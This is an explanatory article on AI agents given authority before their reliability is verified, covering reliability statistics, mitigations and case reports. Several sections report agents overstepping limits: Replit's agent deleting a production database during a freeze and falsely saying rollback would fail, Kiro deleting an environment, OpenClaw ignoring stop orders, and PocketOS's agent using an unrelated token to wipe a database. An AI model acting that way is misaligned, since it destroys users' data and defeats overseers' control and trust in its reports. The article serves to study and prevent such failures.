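# AI agents given consequential authority too early: how they fail and whether deployment has outrun verification

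## What it means to trust an AI agent too early

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code, querying a database, sending a message or making a payment. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text that a person can use or ignore, an agent changes things itself. Software engineers were the first to use agents in large numbers, and businesses are now trying them in customer service, sales and finance. Some agents have deleted data or stopped services that people depended on, and critics conclude that people are giving agents power before anyone has shown them to be reliable. The critics may well be right, but their claim is vague.

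Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy a folder of old test files. The agent has a database credential that a colleague once created for running tests, and nobody remembers that it also gives access to the live customer database. Partway through the job, the agent deletes several thousand customer records from that database.

The deletion command is a tool call, one action that an agent takes through a tool. The agent framework is the software around the model that gives it tools and determines when it must ask a person. An approval step is a point where the agent has to wait for permission. Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines, has an approval step before every action by default, but users can turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without waiting. If the developer had turned on auto-approve, nobody saw the deletion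 command before it ran.

When the developer asked the agent to tidy, they delegated a task and also some decisions, such as which files were rubbish. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people give agents short, underspecified instructions and so hand over considerable discretion about how to do the work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation also transfers authority and raises the question of who answers for the result.

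An agent's authority is everything it is technically able and permitted to do with its credentials, permissions and spending power. The developer had one folder in mind, but the agent's authority also covered the customer database. An agent's autonomy is how much it does between one point of human involvement and the next. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress that the deployment determines autonomy, not the model. An agent that holds the customer key but must ask before every command has a lot of authority and little autonomy. An agent that works all night on a sealed-off copy of the test folder has a lot of autonomy but little authority.

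The harm from the deletion depends on whether anyone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues count trades, database deletions and emails to outsiders as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. But whether a deletion can be undone also depends on the circumstances. If the company has last night's backup, it loses a morning instead of the records. An action is therefore irreversible when people cannot undo its effects with the means they have.

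### Authority and evidence

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. If an agent tidies 95 of 100 test folders correctly, that score measures its capability but leaves out most of what the developer needs to know about the other five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency (whether the same five folders fail on every run), robustness (whether the agent fails if someone renames a folder), predictability (whether it signals doubt beforehand) and safety (whether harm stays bounded when it fails, such as a stray file rather than an empty database). The paper takes this division from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. It treats all four as independent of raw capability, so a very capable agent can be unreliable and a modest one can be highly reliable within a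 narrow job.

Verification means gathering evidence, before or during use, that an agent is reliable enough for the authority it holds. It rarely produces certainty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even developers of general-purpose models often cannot anticipate specific failures or show that they will not occur.

Premature trust means giving an agent more authority than the verification behind it supports. Research on automation uses "trust" in an older and slightly different sense. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it, and they use "overtrust" for an attitude that exceeds what the system can do. But nobody observes a system's capabilities directly, and people have only evidence about them, some good and some bad.

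In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by making the model worse and seeing whether the user's trust falls. A user won over by a polished interface would keep trusting a worse model behind the same interface, so that trust is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good and the user is never disappointed.

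*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) treats one grant of authority as lying within another if the second permits every request the first permits. If G is the set of actions an agent can carry out and E is the set that the evidence supports, then trust is premature when G is not contained in E. This means the agent can do at least one thing the evidence doesn't support, however cautious the rest of the arrangement may be. For example, E might include "delete files in the test folder", while G also includes "delete rows in the customer database".

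E can also shrink, because Shajari counts a piece of evidence only if it is still valid and applies to present conditions. Suppose an agent that trades shares has passed its tests in calm markets. If the market breaks down, those tests no longer cover what the agent is doing, even though its model, tools and credentials are unchanged. Its authority can therefore become premature without anyone granting it more. Shajari tried the scheme only in a simulated trading system, so it is more useful for stating the problem than as proof that such controls prevent harm.

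An agent can therefore have been trusted too early even if nothing goes wrong. If a company gives an untested agent its production database and has a quiet year, either the company was lucky or the agent was good and the company had no way of knowing it. Nor does a failure prove that the trust came too early. US aviation regulators aim for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, so a crash within that allowance would not show that the aircraft was certified too early. To judge whether an agent that destroyed a database was trusted too early, we need to know what somebody had checked beforehand.

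The definition allows for evidence gathered during use, provided the authority starts small. Otherwise every first deployment would be premature, because some evidence comes only from use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives roughly this advice. It recommends widening access and autonomy in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to widen them and when to pull back. Holding back can also mean losing benefits, as it did for the paper-mill operators Lee and See recall, who rejected automated controllers.

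### How agents come to hold authority

Sometimes people give an agent this authority deliberately. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an imagined company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. The company knows what the agent can access but prefers speed, and it may even know that the evidence for trusting the agent is weak.

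Overconfidence differs in that the person misjudges the agent. Lee and See give two examples that predate AI agents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not step in as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours. Expertise does not fully protect against this. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which even data scientists, who had some grasp of the mathematics, came to trust models without warrant. Tomašev and colleagues add that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, which makes them harder for users to judge.

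In the remaining route, the agent inherits credentials or a role that nobody meant to give it. The customer key in the test folder is an example. Wang and colleagues recount a real one, in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited elevated access from an engineer. Unneeded permissions were common before agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privileges than they needed. Both figures describe the systems into which people now put agents, not agents specifically.

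Security specialists recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for any further access to be explicitly authorised rather than inherited from broad permissions assigned at deployment.

One deployment can combine all of these. The developer gave the agent the folder on purpose, may have turned on auto-approve out of misplaced confidence, and gave it the customer database without knowing. Surveys of how far people trust their agents will therefore miss authority that people do not know they have granted.

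### Ways an agent can fail

The same loss of customer records could happen in different ways. The agent might confuse two database addresses and run a correct clean-up in the wrong place, which is incompetent execution. It might find records in the live database that look like leftovers from testing and delete those too, to be thorough, which is overreach, an action beyond what the person had authorised. Or it might follow an instruction to wipe the database that an attacker planted in a file in the folder, in which case the attacker caused the failure.

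Overreach is the least familiar of these, partly because an agent can overreach while completing its task. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four agent products a casual request to clean up a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and one was the only copy of a set of production passwords and keys. Three of the four agents deleted that copy, yet they would have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

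Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the user's request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a location marked in advance as sensitive. An intention that the agent never carries out does not count. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use the looser standard of what a reasonable user would expect. They distinguish overeagerness from sabotage because an overeager agent is still working towards the user's goal. Mittal and colleagues go by what actual users expected, and exclude plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

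These standards will sometimes classify the same action differently. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "implicitly", because a request to tidy up authorises some deletions without listing them. Lim and Neo sensibly have their automated judge flag borderline verdicts, but this does not make the boundary any clearer. Counts of overreach from different studies therefore measure slightly different things.

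Users seem to distinguish overreach from poor work. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that students who used a general-purpose agent regretted its unauthorised actions, not its incorrect output. They wanted to confirm any action that was irreversible or visible to outsiders.

The discussion below concentrates on incompetent execution and overreach. Attacks need different evidence, because an attacker searches for the one input that works, and an agent's error rate on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how well it resists that search. Rabanser and colleagues also leave attacks out of their measurements. But the damage an attacker can do still depends on the authority the agent has been given. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges manipulates a trusted agent with wide privileges into doing what they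 could not do themselves.

### What "too fast" would mean

The claim that deployment exceeds reliability can mean that there are more agents, that each agent has more autonomy, or that each action carries higher stakes. A crude piece of accounting keeps these apart. The harm to expect over some period is roughly

N × k × p × s

where N is the number of agents in use, k the number of consequential actions each takes without review, p the chance that such an action goes wrong, and s the average harm when it does. If N doubles, so do the incidents, even if every agent is as reliable as its job requires. More autonomy raises k, and riskier work raises s. A rising count of incidents does not reveal which of them moved. The average also hides rare disasters, and for that reason Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of their overall reliability figure.

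More autonomous actions are not always riskier. Anthropic had its Claude model score tool calls for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4.

Each of the three readings depends on someone setting a required level of reliability. Aviation's is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. One mistake in a hundred may be acceptable for an agent that deletes scratch files, but not for one that can reach customer records. The Australian guidance sets limits by type of work, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In practice the developer often sets the level without realising it, by choosing permissions and turning auto-approve on or off, and the customers whose records are at stake have no say.

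Users can trust an agent too early even if they give it less autonomy than it could handle, which Anthropic reports from its own data and calls a "deployment overhang". The overhang is a gap between autonomy and capability, but trust is premature when an agent's authority exceeds what has been verified. For example, people may interrupt a capable agent every few minutes and still have left it an access key that nobody has checked.

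The question is whether agents now in use have authority to take actions without anyone having shown, under conditions like those of actual use, that they are reliable enough given the harm a mistake could do. Saying that deployment is moving faster than verification adds the claim that this shortfall is growing. Testing that claim would require measuring both the authority agents hold and the verification behind it on at least two dates.

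## What theory says about proving an agent safe to leave alone

The developer with the test folder could have read the deletion command before it ran. That would have taken a few minutes, and skipping it was reasonable only if those minutes were worth more than the harm that reading would have prevented. In general, it makes sense to let an agent act without review only if

B > p × u × L

B is the expected benefit of leaving the agent alone, and p is again the chance that an action goes wrong. The average harm of a failure, s in the earlier accounting, now splits into u, the chance that nobody catches the failure in time, and L, the loss if nobody does. L has to include what customers and other outsiders lose, or the developer will take risks at their expense.

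Suppose the agent moves old files to a recycle bin that keeps them for 30 days. Skipping the review saves the developer $5 worth of time. In 2% of cases the agent bins a file that somebody needs. There is a 10% chance that nobody misses that file within the 30 days, and recreating it then costs $500. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $500 = $1, so the developer should leave the agent alone. Reviewing would be worthwhile only if the agent binned a needed file more than 10% of the time.

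Now suppose the agent deletes customer records that have no backup. Noticing the mistake afterwards doesn't help, so u is 1. If losing the records costs $50,000, the same 2% error rate means an expected loss of $1,000 to save $5. To break even, the developer needs an agent that goes wrong no more than once in 10,000 times. The agent therefore needs to be a thousand times more reliable for the second job than for the first.

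These figures are invented, but a company can usually roughly estimate B and L for its own case. It is much harder to know that p is as low as 1 in 10,000.

### From one step to a whole job

Most jobs take many steps. If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting through t steps without an error is (1 − p)^t. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has about a 90% chance. A 99% chance requires an error rate of no more than about one in 10,000 steps.

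Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing about 693 steps. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore make much longer jobs possible.

The formula holds only if accuracy stays constant and the agent never repairs a mistake. To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. Each turn, they named one word and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

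The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns. Even when that record contained no errors, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so (1 − p)^t was too optimistic. When the researchers inserted wrong totals, accuracy fell further. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it. A run that has gone wrong once is therefore likely to go wrong again, so the damage comes in clusters, although this effect doesn't make the first mistake happen sooner.

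An agent is more reliable if it can repair its errors. A coding agent that breaks a program, for example, may see a test fail and fix the fault. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step fixes nine in ten of its errors before they matter, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and its chance of a good result after 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But the agent needs some way to notice the error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. Noticing an error also isn't enough when it can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a record.

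Researchers have tried to learn how these effects balance out using tests by the research organisation METR, whose tasks vary in how long they take a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on hour-long tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 50 seconds.

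Ord withdrew this model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the risk of failure falls during a task. If so, agents are worse at short tasks than the half-life model implies. Ord also notes that two curves fit the data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the longest task an agent can do with 99% success, and he calls such figures "deeply uncertain". METR acknowledges in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that its dataset was too small to measure even 95% success with confidence, which is below the 99.99% that the developer with the customer records needs.

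Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that curves of this kind can't show whether risk falls within a task. If some tasks are easy and others hard, the average risk will appear to fall even when the risk in each task is constant. Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available models, doubling the number of steps requested and comparing accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version each time, and longer lists in the prompt were probably the largest single cause. A company that tests an agent on short jobs may therefore overestimate how well it will do the same steps in a long one.

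### How many clean trials are enough

Instead of extrapolating from a curve, a tester can run the agent many times on the action that matters and count the failures. Suppose there are none in n independent trials. An agent with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of such a record. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

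Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 300 clean operations can claim a complication rate below 1 in 100, but not zero.

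To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 times, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. The agent also has to be considerably better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in 30,000 times, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

An agent that passes with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still fail about 100 times a day if it took a million actions daily. By the developer's figures, those failures would cost $5 million a day, the same amount that skipping the reviews would save. The company would keep the savings while its customers bore much of the loss.

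For software, 30,000 trials is a reasonable number, because a tester can run many copies at once. Making sure they are the right trials is harder. If the tester runs the agent 100 times on each of 300 folders, the 30,000 runs cover only 300 different situations. If the agent behaves the same way whenever it sees the same folder, a clean record shows only that it fails on fewer than about 1 folder in 100.

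Testers also have to look thoroughly for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero adverse effects. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, a careless tester would have recorded no failures for the three agents that deleted the passwords.

### What engineers found before AI agents

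Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic with much stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

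This result doesn't carry over directly to AI agents. Few of them need to be that reliable, and Butler and Finelli describe an exception. If a system acts only once a day and a tester can try each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes only about 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second. An agent that deletes records twice a week and that a company can test in thousands of parallel copies looks more like the exception than like flight control. However, their warning that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it does apply to agents.

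Having a second agent check the first may not replace much testing, because both may miss the same errors. If each missed one error in a thousand, independently of the other, only one in a million would get past both. Butler and Finelli examined a similar idea, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the output is chosen by vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

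A company that uses one agent to check another can't safely multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail. One reason, given in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version of a program fails on an input, another version is more likely to fail on it too. Two agents built on similar models could easily misread the same folder. The company therefore has to measure how often the checker misses the first agent's errors.

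Littlewood and Strigini also ask what we can believe about a program after a period without failures. If we begin with no other knowledge, the chance that it survives a further time t after running cleanly for a time t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a company whose agent has just run for a year without a failure can claim only a 50% chance that the next year will also be failure-free. To be 95% confident about the next year, it would need 19 failure-free years. Strong prior evidence can improve these odds, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence rather than from the failure-free year.

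*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it did no worse, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the same fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years, to show it.

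Less serious events are far easier to test for because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 1.6 million miles without any crash would be enough to show that a self-driving car matches the human rate of reported crashes. The required mileage also depends on the standard. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used a different criterion for fatal crashes and concluded that a few million miles would usually be enough, although Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, would need 1.9 billion.

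### Why test evidence goes stale

All these calculations apply to one fixed system in one fixed setting. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to the harm it may do. The only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time again. Replacing the model inside an agent is usually a much bigger change than repairing a fault. If a company checks 200 of its agent's deletions a day, it needs 150 days to reach 30,000. If it switches to a new model every three months, it will never reach that number for any of them.

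The old model's record is still some evidence about the new one, since the two are probably similar. But Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no convincing measure of similarity between software products, so nobody knows how much weight to give that evidence. The developer's reputation doesn't add much either. If all ten of a developer's earlier products met the standard and we know nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11/12 chance of meeting it, or about 92%.

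New tasks cause the same problem even if the model doesn't change. Littlewood and Strigini treat reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment, and mention that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An agent's clean record on test files is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle invoices.

### Having less to prove

A company that wants to deploy an agent now can accept all this but reply that it doesn't need to prove a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 if it can reduce u or L instead.

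Making actions reversible reduces u. If the company in the example keeps deleted customer records for 30 days, the second job becomes much more like the first. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by saving matching checkpoints of what the agent knows and of the environment it works in. The agent can then return to an earlier state and try again with information from the failed attempt, which helped it complete more tasks in the paper's experiments. But this works only inside an environment that the system controls, so it can't take back an email that a customer has already read.

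Restricting permissions reduces L. An agent without the customer key can't delete customer records, whatever its error rate. Nuclear engineers use a similar approach. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British guidelines barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the plant, including separate safety mechanisms, had to provide any further safety required.

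Formal guarantees, mathematical proofs that a system has some property, are most promising for these simple barriers. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it. It should be much easier to prove that a permission checker blocks every command outside the test folder than to prove that an agent will never issue one. Even then, Littlewood and Strigini warn, a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, if the description omits that the test credential also opens the customer database, a correct proof about the folder won't protect the customers.

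Staged rollout means gathering evidence while the stakes are low. The company could let the agent mark records for deletion, have someone check them, and delete them permanently only after 30 days. A wrong mark would count as a failure but cost almost nothing. After 3,000 clean trials, the company could claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If skipping a review saves $5, that rate would justify dropping the check for records worth less than $5,000. After 30,000 clean trials, the company could drop it for records worth up to $50,000.

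Under this scheme, the agent performs the real task on real data, so the company doesn't have to guess whether laboratory results carry over. But the scheme depends on people noticing the wrong marks, which they often fail to do, and a new model would set the count back. Kalra and Paddock recommend something similar for cars, with pilot studies before widespread use and regulations that authorities revise as evidence comes in.

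Waiting for proof can also lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Kalra and Groves that compares two futures. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators delay them until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios the researchers examined, partly because the cars improve faster when they drive more. Kalra, whose spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, adds that a public backlash after a crash could cancel out the gain.

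But the comparison assumes that the first cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, demonstrating that would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A company that believes its agent makes fewer mistakes than its staff has a similar problem. If it is right, every month of delay leads to avoidable mistakes, but it can't know that it is right until it has counted both the agent's mistakes and the staff's.

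## Case reports: agents that destroyed data or stopped services

The example of a developer losing customer records to an agent's cleanup is invented, but several people and companies have reported similar incidents. Four of the reported incidents are described in enough detail to reconstruct the agent's task and authority, what triggered the action, what the agent did, how someone noticed, what data or service was restored, and what people still dispute. Nearly all of that detail comes from people with a stake in the incident. The victims usually wrote the first account, often while still angry, and the companies that sold the tools wrote the reply.

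### Replit, July 2025

On Replit, people describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out and posting about it as he went. Fortune reported the incident from his posts in July 2025. A "code and action freeze" was in force during the incident, so the agent had instructions not to change the live system.

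Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which real users depend on. The deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, with no mechanism to block commands. By the agent's own account, it panicked when some queries came back empty.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running unauthorised commands and ignoring an instruction to wait for human approval. It also told him, wrongly, that rolling back the database wouldn't work. He recovered the data himself, but for a while he believed the loss was permanent, and someone in that position might easily give up on a recovery that would have worked. He told Fortune that he would now challenge a statement like the agent's.

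Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", so nobody disputes that it happened. It remains unclear whether the agent lacked information about the recovery option or made up its answer. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The Kiro incident that Wang and colleagues recount became public about two months later, when four people familiar with it spoke to the Financial Times. According to their account, as reported in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer running it, and its changes didn't need a second person's approval, which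 AWS would normally require. It chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the resulting outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. AWS told The Decoder that the region was one of its two in mainland China. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, so the 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources. AWS wrote an internal review, but how it noticed the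 problem isn't public.

These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the newspaper's sources agree that Kiro had wide permissions. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand, but a misconfigured role deletes nothing until a person or agent issues the command. If the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", as Amazon also told the Financial Times, then AWS trusted the agent too early, whether or not one calls the cause "AI".

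According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so either an engineer had changed that setting, which would mean the approval step was missing, or an engineer approved the deletion, which would mean the step failed. Amazon did not say which in its statement.

AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. This change doesn't indicate whether the user or the agent was at fault, since a company would sensibly tighten access in either case, though The Decoder thinks it fits poorly with the claim of user error.

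The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere within Amazon. A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document about a "trend of incidents" at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before staff met to discuss the document. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it, but outsiders can't check either claim.

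### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct by text message. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had tried it for weeks on a "toy" inbox of unimportant email. It worked well, so she pointed it at her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

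The agent could trash and archive email on its own, and the approval step existed only as a sentence in the conversation. Yue believes her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent framework shortens the record of a long session so that the model can keep working. She thinks the shortened record left out her instruction.

She noticed because she was watching the agent. Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that the agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on her keep list. She replied "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed its processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. There is no mention of permanent loss in the press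 accounts, and people can usually retrieve email from a trash folder.

Accounts differ on how much damage the agent did. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. It is also unclear whether Yue used the right stop command. Another user told her that the single word "stop" makes OpenClaw abort, and PC Gamer points out that her screenshots don't show her trying the word on its own. If that is right, the agent had an emergency stop that Yue, a safety specialist, didn't find in her hurry.

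PC Gamer's writer also wonders whether the incident happened at all. The account rests on Yue's posts and screenshots, but it would be an odd story for an alignment director to invent about herself. Her explanation of the cause is less certain. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and acknowledged that she might have missed something.

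If she is right about compaction, this was also a failure of testing. Her weeks with the toy inbox were evidence only about small inboxes, where the session presumably never grew long enough for compaction to drop the instruction. She said afterwards that she "got overconfident".

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A day after the company lost its database, its founder, Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a practice copy of the service, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.

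The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed an API token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deletions. A single call to Railway, with no confirmation step, deleted the production database and what seemed to be all its backups in nine seconds.

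Crane told Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals [tests] for this." He may have meant the tests Railway continuously runs on its own agent, but those didn't cover this deletion, which came from another company's agent through an old route into Railway's systems.

Early reports got several details wrong, and some of the errors persist. The date is easy to establish. Crane places the deletion on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives 24 April 2026.

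Crane wrote that more than 30 hours had passed without Railway telling him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was by then running again on a three-month-old backup, so the complete outage was shorter than 30 hours, by an unknown amount. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated incident record, misreported this as a 30-hour outage, and Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, as 30-plus hours of downtime. After the outage, customers worked with a three-month gap in their records until Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion.

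Reports of permanent loss are probably wrong too. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, and the OECD record lists "significant data loss". But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is back "with all their data". Crane's message of 27 April confirms the recovery, but not that it was complete, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as "apparently in full". The deletion certainly caused harm that weekend. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

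Three things had to go wrong together. One was that the agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, using a credential from outside its task, instead of asking Crane about the mismatch. This was overreach, and probably also incompetence, since the agent seems to have misjudged what the volume contained. Crane stresses that he was using the most expensive type of model, with written safety rules.

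Because the token also worked in production, a mistake in staging led to the loss of a live database. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Both are partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works, such as one project or environment, but only a separate system for outside apps seems to limit what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have protected production, but Crane may not have been able to create one that could only manage domains.

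The backup design then made the loss look permanent. People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports his account. Human error also caused part of the delay. A Railway employee told Chandler that a support engineer had thought someone was already working on the request.

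An agent that asked first would have deleted nothing, a domain-only token would have blocked the command, and a 48-hour delay would have let Crane undo the deletion. Since any one of these would have prevented a lasting loss, it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages. But the fixes differ in value, because a better agent lowers only its own error rate, whereas a narrow token and a delay also limit the damage from other agents and from tired employees. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

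Chandler describes a similar deletion at DataTalks.Club, an online course provider. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, had Claude Code build a new website on infrastructure that the course platform also used. The agent created duplicates by mistake and, while trying to remove them, deleted the platform's production database. Amazon restored it within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for faster support. He blamed himself for letting the agent decide what infrastructure to create and destroy.

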